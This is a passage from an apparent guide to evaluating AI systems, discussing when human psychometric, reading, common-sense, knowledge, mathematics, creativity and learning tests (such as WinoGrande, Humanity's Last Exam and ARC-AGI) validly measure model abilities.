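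A model could get a humanlike result on a personality test without having anything like a personality. Suppose it always picks "agree a little", which earns 4 points out of 5. For about half the items, agreement indicates the opposite of the trait, so the scorer changes the 4 to a 2. The average is then close to 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so the model's scores would look quite normal even if it ignored the questions.

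The comparison of loadings is weaker evidence than this example because the 470 people differed in character, while GPT-4's 100 sets of answers differed only through randomness in how the model chose its words. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times would probably not reproduce the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but do so because nobody knows how to sample models properly. Still, anyone who interprets a model's score as a human trait needs some evidence that the items work the same way for the model as for people, and this result doesn't provide any.

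Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treat each model as one individual and compare its answers with its behaviour. They gave three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, to 17 models ranging from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check reliability, the researchers changed the questionnaires in ways that should make little difference and counted how many answers stayed the same. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 144 people. Most models also kept at least three quarters of their answers when the researchers changed the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark. But many models were inconsistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. On the sexism questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers after the reversal, while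 the small model Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%.

To test convergent validity, Jung and colleagues checked whether models' scores were related in three ways that psychologists have found in people, and found all three relationships. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with more respect for authority tended to score higher on the protective, condescending kind of sexism (0.43), and those with more concern for fairness tended to have lower hostile sexism scores (−0.37). These figures are very uncertain because the study included only 17 models. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about zero to 0.77, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because several of the models belong to the same families.

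The researchers then gave the models ordinary requests. They asked for reference letters for men and women and counted words associated with gender stereotypes. They also asked where to live in ten American cities, once for a white user and once for a Black user, and compared how prosperous the recommended neighbourhoods were. To test moral values, they asked for advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. If the questionnaires measured anything useful, models that scored higher on a trait should have shown more of it in their responses to these requests. Instead, the correlations were weak or negative. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations.

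Some of the mismatch may come from flaws in how behaviour was measured. In the reference letters, for example, the list of words that count as stereotypically feminine contains "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary pronouns push up the count in letters about women. A better count might change the ranking of the models. The housing test does not have this flaw, yet the questionnaire was misleading there too. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger the caution that developers train into their models, while a request for a letter does not.

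These are attitude tests, which limits how far the finding applies to ability tests. An attitude item has no correct answer, and a model can disagree with a sexist statement but still behave in a sexist way elsewhere. A model that solves a new equation has done some mathematics, even if it used an unexpected method. So the gap between what models say about themselves and what they do gives no direct reason to distrust a mathematics test. But the order of the answer options may also affect scores on multiple-choice ability tests. And the questionnaires agreed with one another as theory predicted but failed to predict behaviour, so agreement between two ability tests would not show that either predicts performance at work.

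### What speaks for human tests

Much of the case for using human tests comes from critics of the practice. Davis calls the science of human testing "powerful and deep" and says that examiners have validated their tests meticulously. Jung and colleagues add that such tests are short, standardised and based on psychological theory. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence behind them.

A test made for machines can also have the faults that critics find in tests written for people. Davis describes the SNLI dataset, in which a program must say whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Programs did well, and researchers took this as progress towards understanding logic in language. It later turned out that a program could often find the answer from the second sentence alone, because the workers who wrote those sentences had used simple tricks, such as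 adding "not" to make a contradiction.

A benchmark made for AI doesn't guarantee invariance between models either. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a company trains its model further on legal texts, the model's average score may rise even though the model is no more capable in general.

Tests written for people also allow AI to be compared with people, which governments in particular want. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, links test scores to people's age, education and occupation. OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports that 59% of workers use literacy every day and read at or below the survey's third proficiency level. A benchmark made only for machines could not provide this figure. The comparison is fair only if the test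 has invariance, meaning that it measures the same ability in AI as in people, but even a flawed comparison may help a ministry decide which occupations to study more closely.

A tester can also keep the methods of human testing but drop the items. Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons against using human tests directly, but writes that ignoring human testing and its techniques would be a mistake. He favours tests that take ideas from human ones but change them profoundly. Jung and colleagues want tests of behaviour that still cover what psychological theory includes in a construct. Sühr and colleagues recommend the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a model for AI research, so they reject less than their title suggests. They want new constructs that distinguish AI systems in useful ways. However, they do not yet have a list of these constructs and leave open what population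 a new test should be calibrated on, so their proposal is not ready for someone who has to choose a test this year.

They also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. However, rankings seem to stay stable only when the models learned from the same data. People did not learn from that data, so a model that beats people on one test may not beat them on another test of the same thing.

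### The OECD's trials with expert judges

OECD researchers tried to compare AI with people before capable general models existed. They asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in PIAAC, rather than running AI systems on it. They did this first in 2016, with 11 experts, and again in 2021. OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes the second trial.

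Another group of 11 experts rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions on a five-step scale, from 0% (AI cannot do it) through "maybe" to 100% (AI can do it). They had to imagine a team with up to a year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test. Because the experts disagreed so much about numeracy, the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate those questions in 2022. The researchers left out undecided experts and counted a question as solvable if more than half of the rest thought AI could answer it.

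| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Success rate of an average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Average share of experts behind the majority view | 78% | 62% |
| Questions on which two thirds of the experts agreed | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |

The literacy result is believable, since the figure for 2016 was 55% and large language models had arrived in the meantime. The numeracy result is much less believable. Five of the 15 experts gave average ratings of 20% or less and four gave 80% or more, so a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable. If the result were correct, AI would have become worse at numeracy since 2016, which the OECD itself considers implausible.

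The experts disagreed mainly about what they were rating. One question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much the firm owes for the last trip. Some experts gave a high rating because they thought a team could train a system on many similar tables. Others doubted that one system could handle this question as well as all the graphs, maps and pictures in the rest of the test. Both sides agreed that narrow solutions were possible and that general mathematical ability was out of reach at the time. The four specialists had clearer instructions but still gave very different ratings, because some counted the progress they expected within the year and one did not.

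The ratings also hint at a failure of invariance. The experts expected AI to answer 67% of the easiest numeracy questions and 75% of those one level up, while adults at the second proficiency level answer 89% and 66%. If the experts were right, the questions that were easiest for people were harder for AI than those at the next level. But the majorities were so thin that this pattern may be due to chance in how the experts voted.

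In 2022 the OECD tried a third panel on science questions from PISA. Its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) compares 12 experts who knew the project with 33 computer scientists who completed a survey, out of 189 approached. The survey group was somewhat less confident in AI, but both groups gave similar ratings, and the OECD decided that the extra experts were not worth the cost.

Researchers later checked the experts' ratings from this trial by giving 16 of the science questions to GPT-3.5, a model released before the ratings were made. It solved 12. If an average rating above 50% counts as a yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16. This hardly supports the OECD's conclusion that experts can correctly assess what current AI can do, because someone who said yes to every question would have been right about 12. The check also included no numeracy questions, on which the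 experts had disagreed most.

Direct tests soon gave clearer results. On PISA science questions, GPT-3.5 scored 66% and GPT-4 84%, according to the OECD. Schleicher, in *ChatGPT and PISA*, reports that OpenAI's models solved 28% of a set of mathematics tasks in March 2022 and 46% a year later. His 46% for GPT-4 is higher than the 40% in another OECD account, presumably because the tasks differed slightly.

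These ratings also go out of date quickly. The experts in the second trial forecast that AI would solve every PIAAC question by 2026, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after they finished. The OECD has since turned to direct measures and keeps expert judgement for choosing and interpreting them. It still considers ratings useful for tasks that nobody has tried to automate, for example because doing so would not be profitable. For other tasks, giving the questions to a model is cheaper and more reliable.

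### GPT-4's exam results

The best-known AI scores on tests written for people are those OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. A table in its report compared the model's results on exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, with those of human candidates. Reports on Claude 3 and Llama 3 later included similar tables. Far stronger models have replaced all of these, so the scores no longer indicate what AI can do, but one of them shows how much the choice of human comparison group matters.

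OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and put that score at about the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced this percentile to results from February sittings. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it the previous July, and these repeat candidates score lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated that the same score would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

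All three percentiles can be correct, because each compares GPT-4 with a different group of people. For a claim that a model performs like a qualified lawyer, the natural comparison is with people who passed, and GPT-4 was about average among them. Even that comparison covers only performance on the exam. Sühr and colleagues fear that headlines about bar exams encourage misplaced trust, and point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. It is unknown whether exam results had influenced those lawyers, but the exam did not test whether a model would invent cases.

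### When to use, adapt or discard a human test

Some tests ask for a sample of the ability being measured, such as a translated page to assess translation skill. Others treat answers as a sign of something else, such as a vocabulary score as a sign of reasoning ability, or a statement about being inventive as a sign of a personality trait. A page translated by a machine is still a sample of translation, but answers used as signs provide little evidence about a machine until someone has shown that the connection found in people also holds for machines.

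A tester can use a test written for people unchanged if the test samples the work being evaluated, the model has not seen the items in training, and the model can take in the questions and answer in the required form. For example, a publisher that wants a model to write answer keys for reading exercises can give it some unpublished exercises. The publisher should report the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, and not convert this into a reading age.

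If the content of a test is broadly right but its designers relied on abilities that a machine may lack, the tester should adapt it. PISA reading questions come fairly close to what the office manager wants from an assistant that summarises reports, but the texts are short and always contain the answer. The manager could use longer reports and add some questions that the report does not answer, to check whether the assistant says that the answer is missing. Rewording known items can help show whether the model has memorised them. Human results from the original test do not apply to the adapted version, so if the manager wants to compare the assistant with staff, some of the staff have to take the new version too.

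The tester should discard a test whose score is only an indirect sign of the trait or ability being tested, unless someone has validated it on AI systems. This excludes personality and attitude questionnaires, timed tests of mental speed, and any conversion of a model's answers into an IQ. A bank that wants to know whether a model treats customers equally can instead send it pairs of applications that differ only in the customer's sex or race and compare the replies.

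When the choice is unclear, the tester can take items that people find equally hard, group them by kind, and compare the model's results across the groups. Similar results make a comparison with people more credible, though they do not prove invariance. If the results differ as much as those for the tables and gauges, the tester should report them separately and not place the model on the human scale.

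## Choosing tests of language, knowledge, reasoning and creativity

Many published tests measure a model's language, knowledge or reasoning, because written questions are easy to write and a program can mark most of the answers. Many of these tests are now too easy for the best models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test guide of the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, lists several standard tests of early 2025 as legacy evaluations, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Suitable tests of creativity are harder to find, because the well-known ones from psychology work poorly on machines.

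### Reading comprehension

A reading item consists of a passage and a question about it. In the SQuAD collection, for example, the test-taker selects the part of the passage that contains the answer. Such items show whether a model can give an answer stated in the passage, but not whether it used the passage, because it may already know the answer to a question about a famous person or event.

To find out, a designer can change the facts. Suppose a passage says that engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in 1950, and the question asks where visitors can see it today. A reader who relies on the passage answers Rome. *MRCEval* (2025), a benchmark with many kinds of reading item, includes some whose passages contradict what models have memorised. Six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all got the same item wrong more often with this kind than with any other. The instructions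 for such items must be clear, since a model that answers Paris may have understood the passage but decided that it was mistaken.

Stronger models have replaced all six, but the method is still useful. The office manager could change a few figures in old public reports and check whether the assistant's summaries contain the changed figures.

Questions whose answers are stated in a short passage probably no longer distinguish between the leading models, since GPT-4 already did well on PISA's reading questions. Artificial Analysis has since retired even AA-LCR, its test of reasoning across long documents.

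### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom wrote most of the items, recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The original example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Each schema is a pair of sentences like these. Any cue that ignores the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right exactly half the time.

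At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and most of the others did no better than chance. By November 2019 a system had reached 90% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, on which people score about 92%. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text, and most were then trained further on similar pronoun problems.

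Some schemas contained cues to the answer despite the twin design. One sentence says that a tree crashed through the roof of a house and "now I have to get it repaired". People write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a program can pick the roof without understanding the sentence. Researchers found 37 such sentences. A system that got these right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so the obvious cues explain only a small part of the 90%. Other researchers blamed subtler patterns, lenient scoring and the presence of the schemas in training data, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these.

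In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test. They collected tens of thousands of items from online workers, paying 40 cents per pair of sentences. To remove hidden cues, they used a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trained 64 very simple programs on random parts of the collection to predict the answers from those numbers. If at least three quarters of the programs tested on an item got it right, the item probably contained a cue and became a candidate for removal. They removed up to 500 items at a time and repeated the process, which reduced about 47,000 items to 12,282.

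In one of the removed pairs, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. A program can match the unflattering word to the unflattering description without knowing anything about climbing.

The best system of 2019 scored 79% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94%. By 2021 a newer system had reached 91%. Kocijan and colleagues found that the filter had often removed only one twin, which left 56% of the items unpaired and without the protection that twins give. Some items were also carelessly written. In one, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, although the sentence already contains the phrase "the square tablecloths".

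*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the WinoGrande items so that the missing word came at the end. All ten open models it tested did worse, and the largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. The paper found that memorised items had little effect, but part of the drop may come from a change in scoring. For the original items, it compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence after each option, and for the reworded items, the probabilities of the options themselves.

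The history suggests some rules for test designers. One is to give credit only when a model gets both twins right. Guessing then earns 25% instead of 50%, and a model that relies on a cue unaffected by the changed word earns nothing. Another is to remove information the task requires and see whether the model still succeeds. For the fallen tree, a tester could show a model only the words "now I have to get it repaired" and the two options. Hernández-Orallo likens these language models to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed able to do arithmetic. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found in 1907 that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been reading the questioner's face.

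A filter based on one model, like WinoGrande's, gives only temporary protection, since later models can find other cues. Even a perfect set of schemas would have been too narrow. Kocijan and colleagues note that their own schemas hardly touch on crafts such as knitting, and they doubt that many small items of one type can ever test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a document and answering questions about it in one's own words, though these are harder to score.

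Their doubts about the common sense of language models date from 2022, and models have improved greatly since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, which extends the twin idea. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly.

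Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that gets 97% of questions right, with errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors had all come from a few families of questions that the model could not do at all, the two figures would have been nearly equal. The best models therefore seem to make occasional mistakes on many easy questions. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved pictures, so the models are even closer to a perfect score on text.

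### Knowledge

A typical knowledge item asks for a fact and has one correct answer. MMLU and its successors use multiple-choice questions, and by early 2025 models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 much harder questions, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, and competed for $500,000 in prizes. One published example asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports.

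The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This filtering is largely why GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out, and it would have produced low scores however much the models knew. The scores also lack a natural human comparison, because nobody is an expert in 100 subjects.

The 2025 paper said the exam was designed to be the final academic benchmark of its kind. The version published in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), calls it only "expert-level". The exam's organisers have since been correcting it and replacing easy questions, so that researchers can switch to a cleaner version once models reach what Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls the noise ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that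 answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and score differences near that level mean little.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, half of which test knowledge and half reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Claude Opus 5.5 got only 58% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The difficulty of each half depends on which questions the specialists wrote and the organisers kept, and the two halves aren't on a common scale, so these scores don't show that the models are better at reasoning than at remembering facts.

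Recall is the easiest ability to test because factual questions have short answers that nobody needs to interpret. Testing understanding usually requires longer answers and a competent marker. Recall is also easy to mistake for understanding, since the two tend to go together in people. A medical student who knows that vitamin K weakens the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has usually also learned how the drug works. A model may be able to state the same fact only because it appeared thousands of times in the training data.

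A question that asks a model to apply its knowledge may still test only recall. Many web pages explain why a patient on warfarin should not suddenly start eating a lot of spinach, which is rich in vitamin K, so a model can recall the answer. A tester could instead invent a drug, describe how it acts in the body and ask which foods would interfere with it. Such a question takes longer to write, but answering it correctly requires reasoning as well as knowledge.

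A model may not need to read the question to answer a multiple-choice item. *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that models do better than chance when they see only the answer options, and distinguishes harmful from harmless reasons for this. One harmful reason is that a model can pick the odd one out, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The reason is harmless if, for example, the options are four statements about cell division and the model picks the only true one, because it has then shown the knowledge the item was meant to test. To tell the two apart, *BenchMarker* shows models only the options and asks them to reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. A tester can avoid most of the problem by asking for short written answers.

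### Mathematics as a test of reasoning

Mathematics has become the most prominent test of reasoning because its problems can be very hard to solve but easy to mark. On the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Markers see only the answer, not the working, so a lucky guess or a faulty argument can earn full marks. Competition problems also leave out part of a mathematician's work, because somebody has already chosen the problem and made sure a good student can solve it in the time allowed.

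Artificial Analysis now lists the 2025 AIME as a legacy test, and research-level math sets are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems by professional mathematicians. Physics tests still leave some room for improvement. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level questions, but Artificial Analysis scores models only on the 40 left after removing those that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads with 72%. If it also solved the other 30, it would score 84% on the full set, so anyone who quotes a result needs to say which set it comes from.

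A high score on such a set does not show that a model can reason in general. Mitchell cites a group of AI researchers who warn against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success on Olympiad problems, because experts also need common sense, adaptability and awareness of their own limits. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested how far success at analogies extended. In a typical item, abc changes to abd, and the test-taker has to change pqrs in the same way. When Mitchell and Lewis reordered the alphabet and asked similar questions, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse. Those models are old, but the check works for any model and takes little effort. Tests labelled "reasoning" may also require quite different abilities from one another.

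Computer-checked proof removes one weakness of competition problems, because the whole argument counts and not just the answer. The best-known example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It says where a certain function, ζ (zeta), equals zero:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad \Rightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

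On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) used separate computer checks to confirm the result and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

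The check establishes that the theorem is true, so nobody has to trust Claude or read millions of lines. People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because the computer cannot check whether these express what mathematicians mean. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 ends in 7, which is true only because there are no such numbers. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, so this reading is manageable.

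The proof is a less conclusive measure of Claude's ability. It is a single success, and people heard about it because it was a success. To measure how often the model can prove open conjectures, a tester would need to list the problems in advance and record the failures. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The result shows what a strong mathematician and the model can do together, but it's hard to say how much the model would have achieved alone.

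Ten weeks before the proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to treating famous problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao and colleagues, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A person who proves a great theorem normally understands why it is true and can teach others, whereas a proof of 17 million lines can be correct without anyone having learned much from it.

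This resembles what happened with the Winograd schemas, which systems solved without the common sense that people were thought to need. But solving a schema had no value in itself, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a result that mathematicians have wanted for over 160 years. The medallists' objection is strong against anyone who treats solved problems as a measure of progress in mathematics. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a system can find long, correct chains of reasoning, because a checked proof is about the best possible evidence of that. To test for understanding, a tester could ask the model to explain the main idea to a specialist, or to say which steps would fail if one assumption were dropped.

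### Creativity

Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is new and good for its purpose. Their best-known tests of creativity measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In J. P. Guilford's alternative uses test, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick. Ellis Paul Torrance's tests add drawing tasks, such as turning an unfinished shape into a picture. Scorers count the answers and the different kinds of answer, rate how rare each answer is, and may also give credit for detail.

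The number of answers means little when a machine can easily list 500 uses for a brick. An answer's rarity depends on the group that supplied the other answers, and a model may have been trained on thousands of published answers to the same question. High scores only modestly predict later creative achievement in people, and that link can't be assumed to hold for machines.

Rarity also ignores quality. Suppose that many people suggest using a brick as a paperweight, one suggests grinding it into red pigment and one suggests using it as a passport. The last two ideas are equally rare, but only the pigment would work. A scorer can also rate quality, but then has to combine the two ratings to get a single score. Suppose one idea gets 5 out of 5 for novelty and 1 for quality, and another gets 3 for each. Adding the ratings gives both ideas 6 points, while multiplying them gives 5 and 9. The choice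 of formula therefore decides which idea counts as more creative, and no formula is generally accepted. It is safer to report the two ratings separately.

Expert judging is slower but measures something closer to what most people mean by creativity. In the method Teresa Amabile described in 1982, people who know a field independently rate finished works, such as poems or collages, relative to one another. If the judges agree well, their average rating is fairly reliable. For AI, the tester should also hide from the judges which works came from a machine.

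Judges can still misjudge quality when they see only an idea. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had AI researchers rate research proposals without knowing who wrote them. The judges found the AI's proposals more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), other researchers carried out some of the proposals, and ratings then fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, but testers should still judge finished work where practical. Novelty is also hard to judge, because a model was trained on far more text than any judge has read, and its idea may come from a source the judge has never seen.

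There is no good single figure for how creative the best AI systems are. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts the most creative systems at level 3 of 5, but its ratings only run to the end of 2024. It rated AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, highest because its solutions were both useful and surprising to people. The result of a board game shows whether a move was good, so judges only have to assess its novelty. Mathematics has the same advantage. Lean confirmed that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, and nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is therefore strong evidence that people working with AI can now produce something both new and good, at least where a computer can check the quality. Testers still need judges to assess the quality of fiction or product design.

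The table lists a suitable instrument for each of the four abilities:

| Ability | Suitable instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Unpublished passages with altered facts, and sets of close variants scored together | A model may find cues that the designer missed |
| Knowledge | Short-answer questions by specialists, with checked answers | Recall can look like understanding |
| Reasoning | New problems with checkable answers, and computer-checked proofs | A correct result does not show how well the model understands it |
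| Creativity | Expert comparison of finished works, without naming their makers | Slow and expensive, and judges may not recognise borrowed ideas |

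## Choosing tests of learning, memory, self-assessment and social understanding

Exams for adults seldom check whether someone can learn a new routine, remember last week's instructions, notice a gap in their own knowledge or work out what a colleague believes. As with common sense, examiners can assume that people have these abilities, but not that machines do. Good tests of them are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties, reports large gaps in the tests available for learning, social cognition, attention and metacognition (self-assessment).

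### Learning

A test of learning has to present something new and measure how much practice the test taker needs to master it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill alone proves little, because developers can buy it with enough training data or program it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

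$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what a system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. Suppose two programs start with equal knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. The program that needed 50 games is more intelligent by this definition.

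Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximate the idea by requiring little prior knowledge and allowing almost no practice. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle that Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the rule is roughly to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles rely on basic notions of objects, small numbers and geometry. Nearly every adult has these notions, though researchers disagree about whether people are born with them.

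ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. Its designers tested over 400 people in San Diego, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, said at the AI Engineer World's Fair that year. They kept only tasks that some people had solved, though any one person might not be able to solve them all. In a public competition that ended in November 2025, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, though not under the competition's limits on computing.

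Both sets of puzzles supply all the information at the start, but ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. At launch, the best AI systems scored 0.26%.

To see how people learn the games, the designers paid members of the public $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the test, reports that players got through about nine games per session and had to stop any game after 30 minutes. *VISTA* (2026) reports that there were 486 participants and explains that the human baseline for each level is the upper median of the number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. If four players finish in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions,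 the baseline is 50. Players who gave up do not count, so the model is compared only with successful players. The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all.

By November 2026 the strongest models had mastered all three tests, as scores published by ARC Prize show:

| Test | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
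|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 97.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

The games can no longer rank the leading models, but they are still useful to someone choosing a cheaper one. DeepSeek's model scores within four points of GPT-6.2 on the oldest puzzles but fails almost completely at the games.

The leading models also learn the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, released in September, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

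The count of actions covers only practice during the game. Chollet's formula also divides by the knowledge and training a model had beforehand, and outsiders don't know how much developers trained their models on similar games between March and September. The scores are good evidence that these models can master a small, unfamiliar game with little practice, but weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

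A model can also get a puzzle right by using a rule the designer did not intend. Mitchell's group asked o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, and two other models to solve simple ARC-style puzzles and state the rule for each. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Those models are old, but asking a model to state its rule is still an easy check. A tester can also add a grid on which the intended rule and the likely shortcut give different answers.

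Some other tests of learning show less impressive results. SuperARC, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles despite its name, tests whether a model can find a short description that reproduces a longer string of data. For example, "write 01 fifty times" reproduces a string of 100 digits. Romero, Orallo and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* that models in the study were not getting better at this, and they suspect that training models to reason at length makes them worse at compression. They also regret the lack of human results, without which it is hard to say how much the finding matters.

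Epoch AI's long board game tests learning over a longer period than the ARC-AGI games do. As of August, models improved little with repeated play. A company that hopes its assistant will get better at a job over several weeks should give it comparable tasks throughout that time and plot the scores.

### Memory

A language model can retain information in its prompt, in outside notes or in its weights. The prompt is the text the model reads before it answers, including the conversation so far. Outside notes are information that the model, or the software around it, saves in files or databases and later copies back into the prompt. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. If a chatbot recalls a user's allergy a month later, it has almost certainly read a note, but an observer cannot tell from the answer alone where the information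 came from.

The simplest test of a model's memory for its prompt is to hide a sentence in a long document, such as "The spare key is in the blue teapot" in a 300-page tax manual, and ask where the key is. This is too easy for a strong model, partly because the sentence stands out. It also tests only whether the model can find information, not whether it can use it, which is what models struggled to do in Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching task. A better item spreads the information out, for example by scattering twelve records of teapots entering or leaving stock through the manual and asking how many teapots remain.

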